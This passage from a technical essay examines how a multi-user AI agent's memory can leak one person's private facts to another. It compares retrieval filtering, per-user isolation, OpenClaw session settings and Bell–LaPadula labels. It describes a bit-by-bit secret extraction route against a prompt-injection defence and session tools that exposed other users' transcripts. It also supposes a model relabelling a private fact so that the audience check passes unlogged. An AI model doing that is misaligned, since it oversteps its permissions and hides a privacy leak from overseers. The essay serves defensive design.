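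The launch example fails this test. With f1 the agent names Bob with probability 0.7, and without f1 it names Alice with probability 0.6, so ω would have to total at least 1.3. Now suppose the agent either replies "May" or doesn't reply, and it replies 60% of the time with f1 and 90% without it. Setting ω("May") to 0.9 covers both cases, so the theorem permits the difference. In effect, the two runs could become identical if each finished more often. If both always finish, the condition requires their probabilities to be equal, which is the full probabilistic form.

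Bob can therefore learn something when a run gives no answer. Garby and colleagues proved that the statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, so a program that rarely gets stuck leaks little each time, but the leaks add up over repeated runs. They describe how CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection, reruns a blocked program in an ordinary loop outside its label tracking, which an attacker could use to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. If Olga's software restarted the agent after every blocked run, Bob might do the same by asking about one month after another and noting which question got no answer.

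The theorem holds even if the model produces false statements, follows hidden instructions or writes malicious code, because the labels restrict whatever it produces. Garby and colleagues do assume that the probability of each reply depends only on the messages in the conversation. A model provider that stored data between calls would break that assumption, since Alice's message could then affect Bob's answer without the labels tracking it. The initial labels must also be correct. The interpreter treats a value without a label as public and trusted, so f1 has no protection if a programmer forgets to label it.

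Garby and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, and the proofs cover both the design on paper and the interpreter that calls the model. An agent they wrote in the language completed 36 of 48 runs of simulated banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs with planted instructions. These tests show that the language is usable, but they do not measure leakage between people because the attacks target one person's account.

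### Three conditions on retrieval

An operator who does not want to rewrite an agent in a new language can start with the search that fills the agent's prompt. Liu distinguishes three conditions on this search, each stricter than the one before. Context exclusion means that no forbidden item enters the prompt. Slot noninterference means that no forbidden item takes up a place in the results, so it cannot push out a permitted one. Selection noninterference means that forbidden items have no effect on the ranking.

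Suppose the search returns two items, and Bob asks who can run the launch. Three relevant items came from the project channel: the launch date (f2), a note that Bob offered to run the rehearsal, and a note that Alice wrote the launch checklist. Alice's private message, "can't run anything in March, medical leave", would rank first. The table shows what four search methods put in the prompt.

| Search method | With f1 in memory | Without f1 |
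|---|---|---|
| Rank everything | f1, launch date | launch date, rehearsal |
| Rank everything, then drop forbidden items | launch date | launch date, rehearsal |
| Drop forbidden items, then rank using word counts from the whole memory | launch date, checklist | launch date, rehearsal |
| Drop forbidden items, then rank using word counts from permitted items | launch date, rehearsal | launch date, rehearsal |

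Ranking everything satisfies none of the conditions. Ranking everything and then dropping the forbidden items satisfies context exclusion, but f1 still takes one of the two places, so the agent doesn't see that Bob offered to run the rehearsal. This may change its answer even though the prompt contains nothing about Alice's leave.

Dropping them first solves that problem and satisfies slot noninterference. But keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, and it may count words across the whole memory. Alice's message makes "run" more common, so a match on "run" counts for less, which in this example is enough to rank the checklist above the rehearsal. The agent then reads a note about Alice instead of one about Bob. Only the last method gives the same prompt in both columns, and it requires separate word statistics for each audience. Liu's system meets the first two conditions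 but does not keep these separate statistics.

If the prompt is the same for both memories and the model has no other source of information, its replies have the same probabilities. Selection noninterference therefore gives the full property for a reply, provided that everything else in the prompt, including recent messages and notices, also meets the standard. Context exclusion alone prevents the most direct leaks but does not give the full property.

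### Looking for violations

For a deterministic system, one pair of runs can disprove noninterference. Hriţcu and colleagues used a tool that generates such pairs at random to test a simple machine with deliberately naive rules for labels. The first failure it found was a pair of four-instruction programs that each wrote the public number 1 to an address that depended on a secret, so an observer could work out the secret by checking which address had changed. An agent could make the same mistake by adding "launch is in May" to Bob's task list instead of Alice's because of f1, since the text is harmless but its location reveals something about f1. The same approach, applied to this machine and a more realistic one, found simple failing examples for more than 45 bugs.

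Random replies make testing much harder. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds with probability 0.5 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Two runs under different conditions disagree half the time, but so do two runs under the first condition. Counting disagreements would therefore miss the difference, so a tester has to repeat each condition many times and compare how often each result occurs.

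Their experiments also show how easily an irrelevant detail can be mistaken for an effect. Changing only the random number that Python uses to order certain lists altered the order in which agents saw their tools, and up to 17% of one agent's test results changed. A comparison between a memory with f1 and one without it should keep such details the same in both, or vary them at random in both.

Even a careful comparison can miss small or rare leaks. By a standard calculation, detecting the gap between 70% and 40% in the launch example with 80% probability takes about 40 replies from each memory, and detecting a gap between 50% and 51% takes about 39,000. If f1 caused one revealing reply in a thousand, a sample of 300 replies would contain none about 74% of the time.

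Testers can settle for showing that any difference is probably smaller than a limit they set beforehand. *Illusion* (2026) describes such a test for decoy links between agents, which should not change the agents' output. The test compares how similar answers are within one condition with how similar they are across the two conditions. It has to allow for small samples, which inflate the measured difference even when the conditions are identical. Passing the test supports approximate noninterference for the sampled tasks, but a different question or secret could still reveal a large difference.

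Comparing prompts takes less work, because the software that assembles them usually behaves predictably. If two memories differ only in forbidden items, any difference between the prompts they produce for the same question is a violation, and one pair is enough to show it. The pairs have to be demanding enough to expose a leak, though. In Liu's comparison, ranking first and filtering afterwards found as many permitted items as filtering first, because the search kept 20 candidates and the eight competing facts about other people never filled the list. With more competing facts, ranking first would have started to lose permitted items.

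No number of test pairs covers every possible memory, so a guarantee needs a proof. Rushby gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the proof to three checks on single steps. First, states that look the same to Bob must give him the same output. Second, if two states look the same to him, they must still look the same after the same action runs in both. Third, an action that he should not notice must leave his view unchanged. A nightly job that merges f1 and f2 into one line that Bob can read fails the second check, because two memories that looked the same to him before the job look different afterwards. Hriţcu and colleagues found that testing such single-step conditions can reveal bugs much faster than testing complete runs.

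### Tasks that need an exception

Strict noninterference would sometimes make Olga's agent plan badly. If Bob asked it to assign work for March, it would have to give Alice tasks as if she were available. It also could not draw up a correct March rota for him, because the rota would show that she is unavailable.

He and colleagues put this objection in mathematical form. Let S be the private fact, C the information that the task has to reveal, and V what the observer sees. Write I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. Then

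I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C).

For the rota, C is who can work in March and S is Alice's medical leave. The first term is what her absence from the rota suggests about the leave, which any agent that completes the task must reveal. The second is anything further the agent reveals, such as by wishing her a quick recovery. An agent can't complete the task under a rule that forbids both terms, but forbidding only the second still protects the reason for her absence.

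Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. Rushby describes a device that encrypts messages. The readable message has to affect the device's output, but only through the encryption unit and a bypass for addresses. He also describes a military system in which top-secret information may reach people with lower clearance only through a component called the downgrader. In both cases, the policy allows the secret to have an effect only through specified routes. Goguen and Meseguer had already objected to the usual alternative, a "trusted process" free to ignore the policy, and wanted precise rules for such components as well.

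For Olga's agent, an explicit exception might be that Bob may learn when Alice is unavailable but not why. The comparison of two memories still works if it is limited to memories that agree on the dates. One might record medical leave in March and the other a holiday in March, and everything Bob sees must have the same probabilities in both cases. He et al. build their pairs of worlds this way, keeping fixed whatever the task needs. *AgentSecBench* (2026) likewise defines noninterference "with permitted leakage" for agents.

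The LLMbda calculus puts one kind of exception in the program, where a reviewer can find it. Its "endorse" command marks untrusted data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues proved that using it cannot release a secret. Swapping the roles of trust and secrecy would give a command that releases secrets without affecting trust. They contrast such explicit exceptions with systems that relax their rules in the background, where a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell an intended release from a leak.

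Someone still has to decide which exceptions are appropriate, and an overly broad exception can make the standard meaningless. If Olga allowed Bob to learn "anything useful for planning", testers would compare only memories that agree on everything useful for planning. The reason for Alice's leave might count as useful because it suggests how long she will be away, in which case the test could not detect whether that reason leaked to Bob.

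## Separate memories for each user, channel or tenant

An agent can't reveal Alice's leave to Bob if it has no access to her message while it serves him. Isolation ensures this by dividing the memory into parts that no information flows between. If each conversation i has its own part, M_i, then during a turn in that conversation the agent reads only M_i and the conversation's messages, and writes only to M_i.

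This gives noninterference. Suppose two memories, M and M′, have the same part for the project channel but different parts for Alice's private conversation. When Bob asks who can run the launch, the software builds the prompt from the channel's part, so the prompt is the same under M and M′, and each possible reply is as likely under one as under the other. Whatever the agent saves goes back into the channel's part, so that part is still the same in both cases at the next turn, and the argument applies to every later turn. The result doesn't depend on how careful the model is, because the model never reads f1.

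Isolation also contains errors, such as Bob's convention about the working week, which an audience check would let into Alice's private conversation.

The argument fails if the conversations share anything else that the agent can change. They often share a folder, a calendar and an email account. If the agent adds cover for Alice's leave to the calendar, it may read that entry when Bob asks about the launch, even though their memories are separate. Shared caches and hardware can also carry information, though less obviously.

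### Six ways to enforce the boundary

An operator can enforce a partition at several levels, and they differ mainly in how much one programming mistake exposes.

| Enforcement | What keeps f1 from Bob | What one bug exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model obeys a rule not to mention it | Anything in the prompt, even without a bug |
| Metadata filter on a shared index | The agent's code limits each search to one conversation | Everyone's items, if one search omits the limit |
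| Namespaces with access rules | A separate service rejects requests outside the permitted namespaces | Every namespace that the agent's credentials cover |
| Row-level security | The database limits every query to the current user's rows | One user's rows if the code gives the wrong identity, or the whole table if the policy is wrong |
| Separate databases | The agent's code connects to one database at a time | One whole database, if the code opens the wrong one |
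| Separate processes and credentials | The program that serves Bob has no means of opening Alice's store | That program's own data, unless the bug is in the layer between programs |

Instructing the model to keep memories separate does not partition them, because the model still reads everything and then has to choose what to withhold. Models often got this wrong in the *GATEMEM* tests.

With a metadata filter, the software stores each item with a field such as the user's ID, and each search asks only for items with the right value. All items still share one index, so the protection depends on programmers including the filter in every search. A mistake when saving is just as serious, because an item stored under the wrong ID will pass the filter for the wrong user. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), list a fix for this kind of problem, "Isolate LanceDB memories by agent". LanceDB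 is a database for searching by meaning. Even with a correct filter, items that a user isn't allowed to see may still affect how that user's results are ranked.

Namespaces, which are named sections of a store, much like folders, move the access check out of the agent's code. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends building their names from the user and session IDs. With a template such as /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences, the memory service fills in the user's ID at the time of the call, so each user gets a separate section. A separate access policy lists the namespaces that the agent's role may reach, so the authorisation layer should refuse the request if the agent builds a wrong name.

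That second check is most useful between agents. AWS advises giving each agent its own role, but a support agent that serves every customer needs a role that covers every customer's namespace. If faulty code inserted Alice's ID while handling Bob's request, the role would still permit access to Alice's memories. To block this, the operator would need credentials that work for only one user at a time. AWS also recommends an alarm for attempts to retrieve items across namespaces, which could reveal such a fault after it happens.

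AWS accepts shared namespaces if the operator creates them deliberately, for example to hold product information that every support agent needs. It objects to sharing by default, partly because a single planted falsehood could then affect every session.

Row-level security puts the user filter inside the database. The agent's code sets the identity of the user it is serving, and the database returns only that user's rows, even if a query omits the filter or requests someone else's rows. Data can still leak if the identity is wrong. Programs often reuse database connections to save time, and if a connection is still set to Alice's identity when Bob's request arrives, Bob gets her rows. Databases also usually exempt some administrative accounts from these policies, so the policies don't protect an agent that logs in with such an account.

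Separate databases limit a mistaken query to one store, but they do not help much if the same program can open all of them, as in OpenClaw. The program must select the right store each time, and a tool designed to read several stores will cross the boundary even without a bug.

### OpenClaw's settings in November 2026

OpenClaw calls the stored history of a conversation a session. According to its *Session management* page, each group chat and each room has its own session by default, but direct messages all share one. A shared session is convenient when only one person writes to the agent privately. For agents with several users, *Session management* warns that "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob" and tells operators to isolate direct messages.

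Doing so closes only some of the routes from Alice's private conversation to Bob's.

| Route for f1 | Default settings | Direct messages isolated |
|---|---|---|
| One shared transcript | Open | Closed |
| Recall from other private conversations | Open | Closed, unless the operator turns recall on |
| Notes in the agent's workspace | Open | Open |
| Tools that read other sessions | Open | Open, unless the operator restricts them |

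The transcript setting, dmScope, has four values. The default, "main", uses the shared session. With "per-peer", each sender has one session across all messaging services. OpenClaw recommends "per-channel-peer", which gives each combination of sender and service its own session, so Alice's Telegram and WhatsApp messages go to different sessions. The fourth value, "per-account-channel-peer", also separates sessions by the account on which the agent receives messages.

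If Alice is annoyed that the agent forgets her when she changes apps, Olga can use identity links to declare that two accounts belong to the same person. A wrong link would put Bob in Alice's session, where the transcript includes her message about the leave.

Groups have a similar setting. By default, each group has its own session, but the main session receives short notices about what happens in the groups. Olga is allowed to see everything, so these notices are harmless if only she uses the main session. If direct messages are not isolated, everyone who writes to the agent privately shares the main session, and a notice about one group can reach people outside that group.

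When recall across private conversations is on, the software searches an agent's other private transcripts before the agent replies privately, and may add relevant excerpts to the prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Enabling active memory*, groups neither supply nor receive these excerpts. Recall is on by default for personal installations and off by default once any isolation of direct messages is configured, but an explicit setting overrides the default. An operator who isolated direct messages and then switched recall back on would let the agent use Alice's transcript in its private replies to Bob.

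The notes are a bigger problem because dmScope does not divide them. They belong to the agent's workspace, which its sessions share. The day's notes could easily include "Alice away in March, medical", and other sessions can search them. Sessions don't even need to search for the long-term file, since OpenClaw describes it as loaded into every fresh session. The August release notes list a fix, "Keep private root memory out of shared chats", but Bob's private conversation with the agent is not a shared chat.

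### Tools that read other people's transcripts

OpenClaw also gives its agents tools for listing, reading and searching sessions. In February 2026, a security advisory reported that these tools could access more sessions than some operators intended. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the problem as medium severity (6.9). In versions up to 2026.2.14, an agent shared by people who did not fully trust each other could expose one person's session transcript to another. The risk was generally low for an agent with one user or a trusted group.

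The fix added a setting with four levels. "Self" allows a session to see only itself, and "tree" adds the sessions it has started. "Agent" covers all sessions of the same agent, and "all" covers every agent on the gateway. The fix made "tree" the default, which was narrower than before, except that the main session could see all of the agent's other sessions. OpenClaw's *Session tools* still describes this exception.

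OpenClaw later reversed the default. In *v2026.9.2* (2026), it told operators of shared gateways to review their settings before upgrading, because agents with session tools could now read other agents' conversations by default. By November the documented default was "all", which included other users' transcripts. Agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment for their tools, could still read only their own session and those they had started, but agents outside a sandbox could read sandboxed agents' sessions.

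The tools also returned more of what they found. In October, OpenClaw's page said that the transcript-reading tool removed passwords and similar credentials from its results. The November version says that the tool returns them unmasked.

If Olga had isolated direct messages as advised and changed nothing else, Bob could ask in private who will be available in March, and the agent could search Alice's session for the answer. Setting the tools to "self" would prevent this, but an agent with general file access might still directly open the database, a single file where OpenClaw keeps all of that agent's sessions by default.

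OpenClaw does not consider the wide default a vulnerability. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one gateway for a single operator or for a team whose members trust each other, and describes the session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". The key determines which conversation a message joins, but does not prove that anyone may read that conversation. This position is consistent and makes sense as a defence against attackers, because anyone who can message an agent with powerful tools can direct those tools.

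It does not help Alice, though. She may trust Bob with the company's servers and still not want him to know about her medical leave. A trust boundary groups people by whether they might attack each other, while the right audience differs from fact to fact. Two colleagues who trust each other completely can both be in the audience for the launch date when only one of them is in the audience for f1.

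OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental command that creates a "cell" for each tenant. A cell is a complete gateway in its own container, a package that separates a program from others on the same machine. Each cell has its own storage, credentials, messaging accounts and network. If Olga put Carol in a separate cell, a faulty session tool in the project team's cell could not read f3, because Carol's transcripts would not be in any storage the tool could reach.

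The administrator of the machine can still read every cell, and a flaw in the container software could break the separation. OpenClaw suggests stronger containers or small virtual machines for riskier tenants, and separate machines for hostile ones. These measures don't prevent leaks between Alice and Bob, who need an agent in the same channel.

### How ChatGPT and Claude divide memory

An ordinary ChatGPT memory belongs to one account. It may draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The user can also divide related chats and files into projects. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant in Slack, divides memory by channel instead.

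| Place | What the assistant can draw on there | Whether conversations elsewhere can use its records |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT project, default memory, personal and Business plans | Saved memories, the project's chats and chats elsewhere | Yes |
| ChatGPT project, default memory, Enterprise and Edu plans | Saved memories and the project's chats | Not its chats |
| ChatGPT project, project-only memory | The project's chats and files | No |
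| ChatGPT locked chat | The account's regular memory | Not new messages, while it stays locked |
| Claude Tag, public channel | Memory from all public channels | Yes, throughout the workspace |
| Claude Tag, private channel | Its own memory and the public channels' memory | No |

So the same default setting has different effects on different plans. Someone who moved from an Enterprise account to a personal one could reasonably, but wrongly, expect a project to stay separate.

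According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, every shared project must use project-only memory and has no access to its members' personal memories or instructions. It keeps that setting even after the owner removes all the other members. Olga can therefore share a project without ChatGPT bringing in facts from her private chats. The project itself is not divided further, and members can read its chats and files. If Alice mentioned her leave in a chat there, Bob could open the chat and read it. The owner can also let anyone with a link join, and newcomers can see what people wrote before, so an old item can gain readers without leaving the project.

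OpenAI is retiring ChatGPT's group chats, which put several people into one conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026, although some existing groups can still send messages. Group chats did not use personal memory, according to *Feature Request*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum. The user complained that ChatGPT treated even the group's creator like a stranger, and asked for an option to load the creator's memory. If Olga had used such an option, it could have brought f1 and f3 into a chat with Bob.

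In a private channel, Claude Tag reads the shared memory from public channels but saves only to the private channel's own store, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Strict isolation would forbid this reading, but it does not harm confidentiality because everyone in the private channel can already see the public channels. When a private channel becomes public, new sessions stop reading the memory saved while it was private. This keeps those notes from reaching a wider audience, but the original members lose them too.

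*How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) describes Claude's chat memory outside Slack as separate for each project. Since August 2026, this memory has also excluded topics such as health and beliefs unless the user includes them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A filter like that would probably keep f1 out of Olga's store, but Olga and Alice would lose it as well. It probably would not catch f3, since a client's budget is neither a health matter nor a belief.

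### What separation costs

Ideally, Olga would have one store for each audience. She belongs to all of them, so only the other participants vary. Each of the n others is either in an audience or not, so there can be up to 2ⁿ audiences. That is 8 for Alice, Bob and Carol, 1,024 for ten people, and more than a million for twenty.

An operator needs to create only the stores that people use. If Olga, Alice and Bob each write to the agent privately, the example has five stores, which are easy to keep: one for Olga alone, one each for Olga with Alice, with Bob and with Carol, and one for the project channel.

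A person usually has a right to more than one of these memories, but strict isolation lets the agent use only one in each conversation. Bob may see what is in both his private store and the project channel's, yet when he asks privately about the launch, the agent can't tell him that it moved to May. In general, if k people besides Olga can read a reply, the agent could properly use any store whose audience includes all k, and there are up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of those. For Bob's private conversation, that is four of the eight possible audiences, two of which are in use. Liu has measured how much strict isolation reduces recall.

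Olga loses the most from this isolation. She is allowed to see everything in all five stores, but if she privately asks for a launch plan, the agent can't use the new date or Alice's leave. She would have to repeat both facts, even though the agent already has them in other stores, and her private store would then hold copies.

The software could itself copy f2 into the private store of everyone in the project channel. Bob would then get the right answer. But if the launch moved again, to June, the software would have to correct every copy, and if it missed Bob's, the agent would give him one date in the channel and another in private. The software would also have to find every copy if someone asked to delete the fact.

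Another option is to keep one store per user, which the agent uses in all of that user's conversations. This needs only n + 1 stores and is easy to explain, but a user's ID does not record who else was present when a fact was shared. Alice's store would contain both f1, which she told the agent privately, and her remark in the project channel that she wrote the launch checklist. If she asks in the channel who can run the launch, the agent searches her store, finds both facts and may answer with f1 where Bob can read it.

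When Bob asks the same question, the agent searches his store instead. It finds nothing about Alice's leave, but it also misses the checklist, even though Bob was there when Alice mentioned it. The agent therefore shares too much when Alice asks and too little when Bob does. Adding the conversation's ID would separate Alice's two facts, but the agent would again have no memory of the project channel when Bob wrote to it privately.

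## Bell–LaPadula rules and lattices of labels

Strict isolation stops the agent from telling Bob in private about the launch date, even though he saw it in the project channel. It also stops the agent from repeating Bob's private messages in the channel, where Alice would see them. The Bell–LaPadula rules, from the 1970s, would let the agent tell Bob the date and still keep his private messages out of the channel.

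Bell and LaPadula began developing a mathematical model of computer security at MITRE, an American research organisation, in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) and revised it until 1976. They intended the model for computers that held military documents for users with different clearances.

### No reading up, no writing down

In this model, every document has a label (L, C). L is a level, such as secret or top secret, and C is a set of compartments, which are subject areas such as submarines or planes. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

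(L₁, C₁) ≥ (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Some labels are not comparable. Bellovin (2005) gives the example of a secret clearance for submarines and a top-secret clearance for planes, neither of which dominates the other.

The rules govern subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which hold data, such as files. Each subject acts for one user and has its own label. With λ(x) for the label of x, Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the two rules as follows:

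- A subject s may read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The first rule, the simple security property, forbids reading up. The second, the *-property (pronounced "star-property"), forbids writing down. Ordinary file permissions also apply, so a program that satisfies both rules may still be denied access.

The second rule stops a program with a secret label from writing even a harmless public memo. Sandhu explains the reason for this strictness with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick would never betray Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. File permissions don't prevent this, because Dick may read the file and may create and share new ones. Under the second rule, an editor that can read Tom's file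 cannot write to anything Harry can read.

The rule applies only to programs, because people are trusted not to leak what they know. Someone with a secret clearance can write a public memo by logging in at the public level, where the programs they run cannot read secrets. Sandhu assumes that anything a program can read may end up in anything it can write.

This assumption fits a language model even better than a text editor, because the model can reveal what it has read even when answering an honest question.

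### Labels for combined facts

An answer often draws on several items, so it needs a label too. Denning worked out how to determine this label in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Let A → B mean that information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B, and let A ⊕ B be the label of anything computed from information labeled A and information labeled B.

First, A and B must each be allowed to flow to A ⊕ B. Otherwise, a program that may store a + b somewhere but may not store a there could get around the ban by setting b to zero. Second, if A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊕ B may flow to C too, because a program could copy the two values to C separately and combine them there. A ⊕ B is therefore the lowest label that both can flow to, called their join. Denning showed that a finite set of labels with such joins and a lowest label forms a lattice, in which every two labels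 also have a highest label that can flow to both.

Completely separate memories do not form a lattice, because no label covers an answer that combines two of them. Sandhu fixes this by adding a top label that information from every memory may reach. Olga's private conversation could have that label, which would let her launch plan use everything the agent holds.

In an agent's memory, an item's audience can serve as its label instead of a level and compartments. Fewer readers mean a higher label, so A → B holds when B ⊆ A. The join is the intersection, since a person may see a combination only if they may see every part of it. Compartments can express the same labels if each one stands for a person who may not see the item. Then f1 has the compartments {Bob, Carol}, f2 has {Carol}, f3 has {Alice, Bob}, and a combination has the union of its parts' compartments.

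An answer built from f1 and f2 has the label

{Olga, Alice} ∩ {Olga, Alice, Bob} = {Olga, Alice}.

The agent may give this answer to Alice in private but may not post it in the project channel. With f3 as well, the label is

{Olga, Alice} ∩ {Olga, Alice, Bob} ∩ {Olga, Carol} = {Olga}.

Only Olga is allowed to see an answer built from all three facts. This is true even if the answer is just the word "May", because the label depends on what the agent read, not what it wrote.

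An agent may also write to several places on one turn. If it reads items with audiences A₁, …, Aₘ and writes to places with viewers V₁, …, Vₙ, the two rules together require

V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ ⊆ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₘ.

Everyone who can see any of the output must be allowed to see all of the input. If the agent replies in the project channel and also adds a calendar entry that Carol can open, she counts as a viewer, so the agent may not use f2.

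As with separate stores, operators would probably need only a small fraction of the possible labels. Sandhu describes a lattice, based on common military practice, that uses 21 of 1,024 possible labels.

### Agent, session or turn

To apply the rules, Olga must decide what the subject is. It could be the whole agent, a session or a single turn.

Suppose the whole agent is one subject with one label. Each time it reads an item, its label rises to the join of its old label and the item's label. Denning describes older systems that worked this way, including ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the 1960s. The table shows what happens to Olga's agent.

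| Event | The agent's label afterwards | Where it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Olga, Alice, Bob, Carol | Any conversation among these four |
| Reads f2 | Olga, Alice, Bob | The project channel, or any of the three in private |
| Reads f1 | Olga, Alice | Alice's or Olga's private conversation |
| Reads f3 | Olga | Olga's private conversation |

The label never falls, so from then on the agent can write only to Olga. This can happen even sooner, because private messages from any two people are enough: {Olga, Alice} ∩ {Olga, Bob} = {Olga}. If Alice and then Bob write to the agent in private, the agent cannot answer Bob once it has read his message.

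A fixed label for the whole agent is no better, because a label low enough to let it write in the project channel would prevent it from reading f1, even to answer Alice in private.

If each session is a separate subject, its label can be the set of people in the conversation. The project channel's session can then read f2 but not f1. Bob's private session can also read f2, so the agent can tell him when the launch is. If Alice asks in the channel who can run the launch, the session may not read f1 to answer her, even though she may see f1 herself. She is in the same position as someone with a high clearance who has logged in at a lower level.

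If Carol joins the project channel, its session can keep writing there only if its label falls to include her, but the transcript still contains f2, which she has no right to see. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) warned against freely lowering the label of a process that has a memory. He also noted that if processes had no memory, the second rule would be too strict, because a program could safely write to a lower label as long as it wasn't reading anything higher at the same time. The only sensible interpretation he could think of was that a process remembers things until its label changes.

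That assumption is odd for an ordinary program, but software can make it true of a language model, which retains nothing between calls. Each turn can be a new subject if the software identifies the viewers, builds the prompt only from items that all of them may see, sends the output only to those viewers, and then discards the prompt. An audience check on retrieval covers the reading part of this process.

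A fresh subject solves the problem only if the software rebuilds the prompt. Suppose Olga asks in private for a launch plan, and Bob writes to the agent next. By default, OpenClaw keeps their direct messages in one transcript. If the software labels Bob's turn {Olga, Bob} but leaves that transcript in the prompt, the model can still read f1 and f3, so the new label is wrong. The label is also wrong if a summary of the earlier conversation or the result of an unfinished tool call carries over. Anything kept after a turn must have its own label and pass the check again.

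Denning described a similar choice for programs that serve one customer after another. The usual solution was to stop the program from keeping anything between customers, but with flow control it could keep nonconfidential data. Fresh turns give Olga's agent the same advantage over isolated memories. Label creep remains, because a note saved during Olga's private turn gets the label {Olga} even if it contains only the launch date.

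### Labels that change

Bell and LaPadula called a machine state secure if all current accesses satisfied the two rules and the ordinary permissions. They also gave conditions under which a system that starts in a secure state stays in one. McLean objected that a system could meet this definition and protect nothing. His example was System Z, which responds to any access request by lowering every label to the lowest level, recording a permission and granting the request. Every state is secure by the definition, because no access can break the two rules when every label is at the lowest level.

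An agent with a tool for editing audiences could behave the same way. Suppose Bob asks about March, and the model decides that the team needs to know. It adds Bob to the audience of f1 and then retrieves f1. The audience check passes, so a log of failed checks would have no record of the retrieval.

McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states. Defenders of the model answered that it already included tranquility, the principle that labels do not change. McLean replied that the 1976 version did not mention tranquility and that one of its rules violated it. He also did not think a complete ban on label changes would be practical.

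Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the model. He wrote that the 1973 report had included tranquility, that the model had never been presented as covering every aspect of security, and that System Z's rule could even be useful. His example was a computer that soldiers carry near the front. If the soldiers are about to be captured, the computer overwrites every file and then marks everything unclassified.

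The example shows that mass relabelling can be legitimate, but it also supports McLean's main point. The relabelling is safe only because the computer has already overwritten the files, and Bell acknowledged that the model doesn't represent the overwriting. A computer that relabelled the files without overwriting them would therefore also meet the definition.

Bell distinguished strong tranquility, under which labels never change, from weak tranquility, under which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. The weak form suits an agent's memory better, because Alice may later decide that Bob can know about her leave. The software should then let her widen the audience of f1, but never let the model do so on its own.

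Making a label stricter can leak information. Suppose Bob can see a task that reads "Alice: rehearsal in March". In a private turn with Alice, the agent learns f1 and restricts the task to Olga and Alice. The task disappears from Bob's list, and he may guess why. Denning and Sandhu describe this problem. Sandhu considers such a change safe when the subject making it has the same label the object had before, because the change then cannot depend on anything more secret. Under this rule, a turn in the project channel could restrict the task, but the private turn with Alice could not.

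### Programs exempt from the rules

Some useful programs have to write down. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the MITRE work, let "trustworthy" subjects ignore the second rule, but only if someone demonstrated that they would not cause the leaks it was meant to prevent. Bell later explained that the exemption was made because the original rule had been too simple for a secure Unix prototype. Sandhu describes another exception in Lipner's design for commercial data processing, which let the programs that control the system write down.

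The nightly job that condenses the agent's memory is a poor candidate for an exemption, although an operator might want one because the job reads everybody's items and writes notes for several audiences. A language model does the condensing, and nobody can currently demonstrate that it will never put f1 into a note that Bob can read. A short ordinary program that copies only the launch date between records would be a much better candidate, since a programmer could check everything it does. The operator could also avoid the exemption by running the job separately for each audience.

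The rules also leave out covert channels, through which a program can signal indirectly, for example by how much memory it uses.

### Biba's reversed rules

The two rules protect confidentiality but not integrity. They permit writing up, so a turn in the project channel may write to Olga's private notes. If Bob wrongly says in the channel that the launch is in June, the agent could overwrite the correct date in her notes without violating either rule. Some versions of the model prevent this by letting a subject write only at its own level, but Bob's mistake could still replace the correct date in the channel's records.

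Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity. Let ω(x) be a label for how far x can be trusted. In Sandhu's notation, his strict policy is:

- A subject s may read an object o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Suppose dates that Olga has confirmed have high integrity and ordinary chat has low integrity. A turn that reads Bob's message must then have low integrity, so it cannot change a confirmed date. The agent can tell Bob the confirmed date and pass on his claim, but Olga has to approve any correction. This is safer but less convenient, because it also blocks the correction when Bob is right. Biba's rules also protect a wrong date if Olga confirms it.

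Confidentiality and integrity need separate labels. If one label served for both, a subject could read and write only objects with exactly its own label, which would be isolation again. With separate labels, each access must satisfy both sets of rules. Sandhu reports that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military worked this way. He also points out that the two models are mathematically the same, since flipping the integrity lattice upside down turns Biba's rules into Bell and LaPadula's.

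### Taint labels as Bell–LaPadula labels

Many tools for finding privacy leaks label data at its source, for example as location data, and apply the same label to everything computed from it. *Privacy Assessment of Software Architectures based on Static Taint Analysis* (von Maltitz, Diekmann and Carle, 2016) gives a computer-checked proof that these "taint labels" are equivalent to a simple form of Bell–LaPadula.

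They draw a system as a graph whose arrows show where data may go. Each component v has a set of taint labels t(v), and the taint condition requires t(v₁) ⊆ t(v₂) for every arrow from v₁ to v₂. In their form of Bell–LaPadula, each component has a level, and data may go only to components at the same or a higher level. The theorem states that the taint condition holds exactly when the Bell–LaPadula condition holds for each taint label a separately, where a component is confidential if its set contains a and unclassified if it does not. This works because one set contains another exactly when it contains every element of the other.

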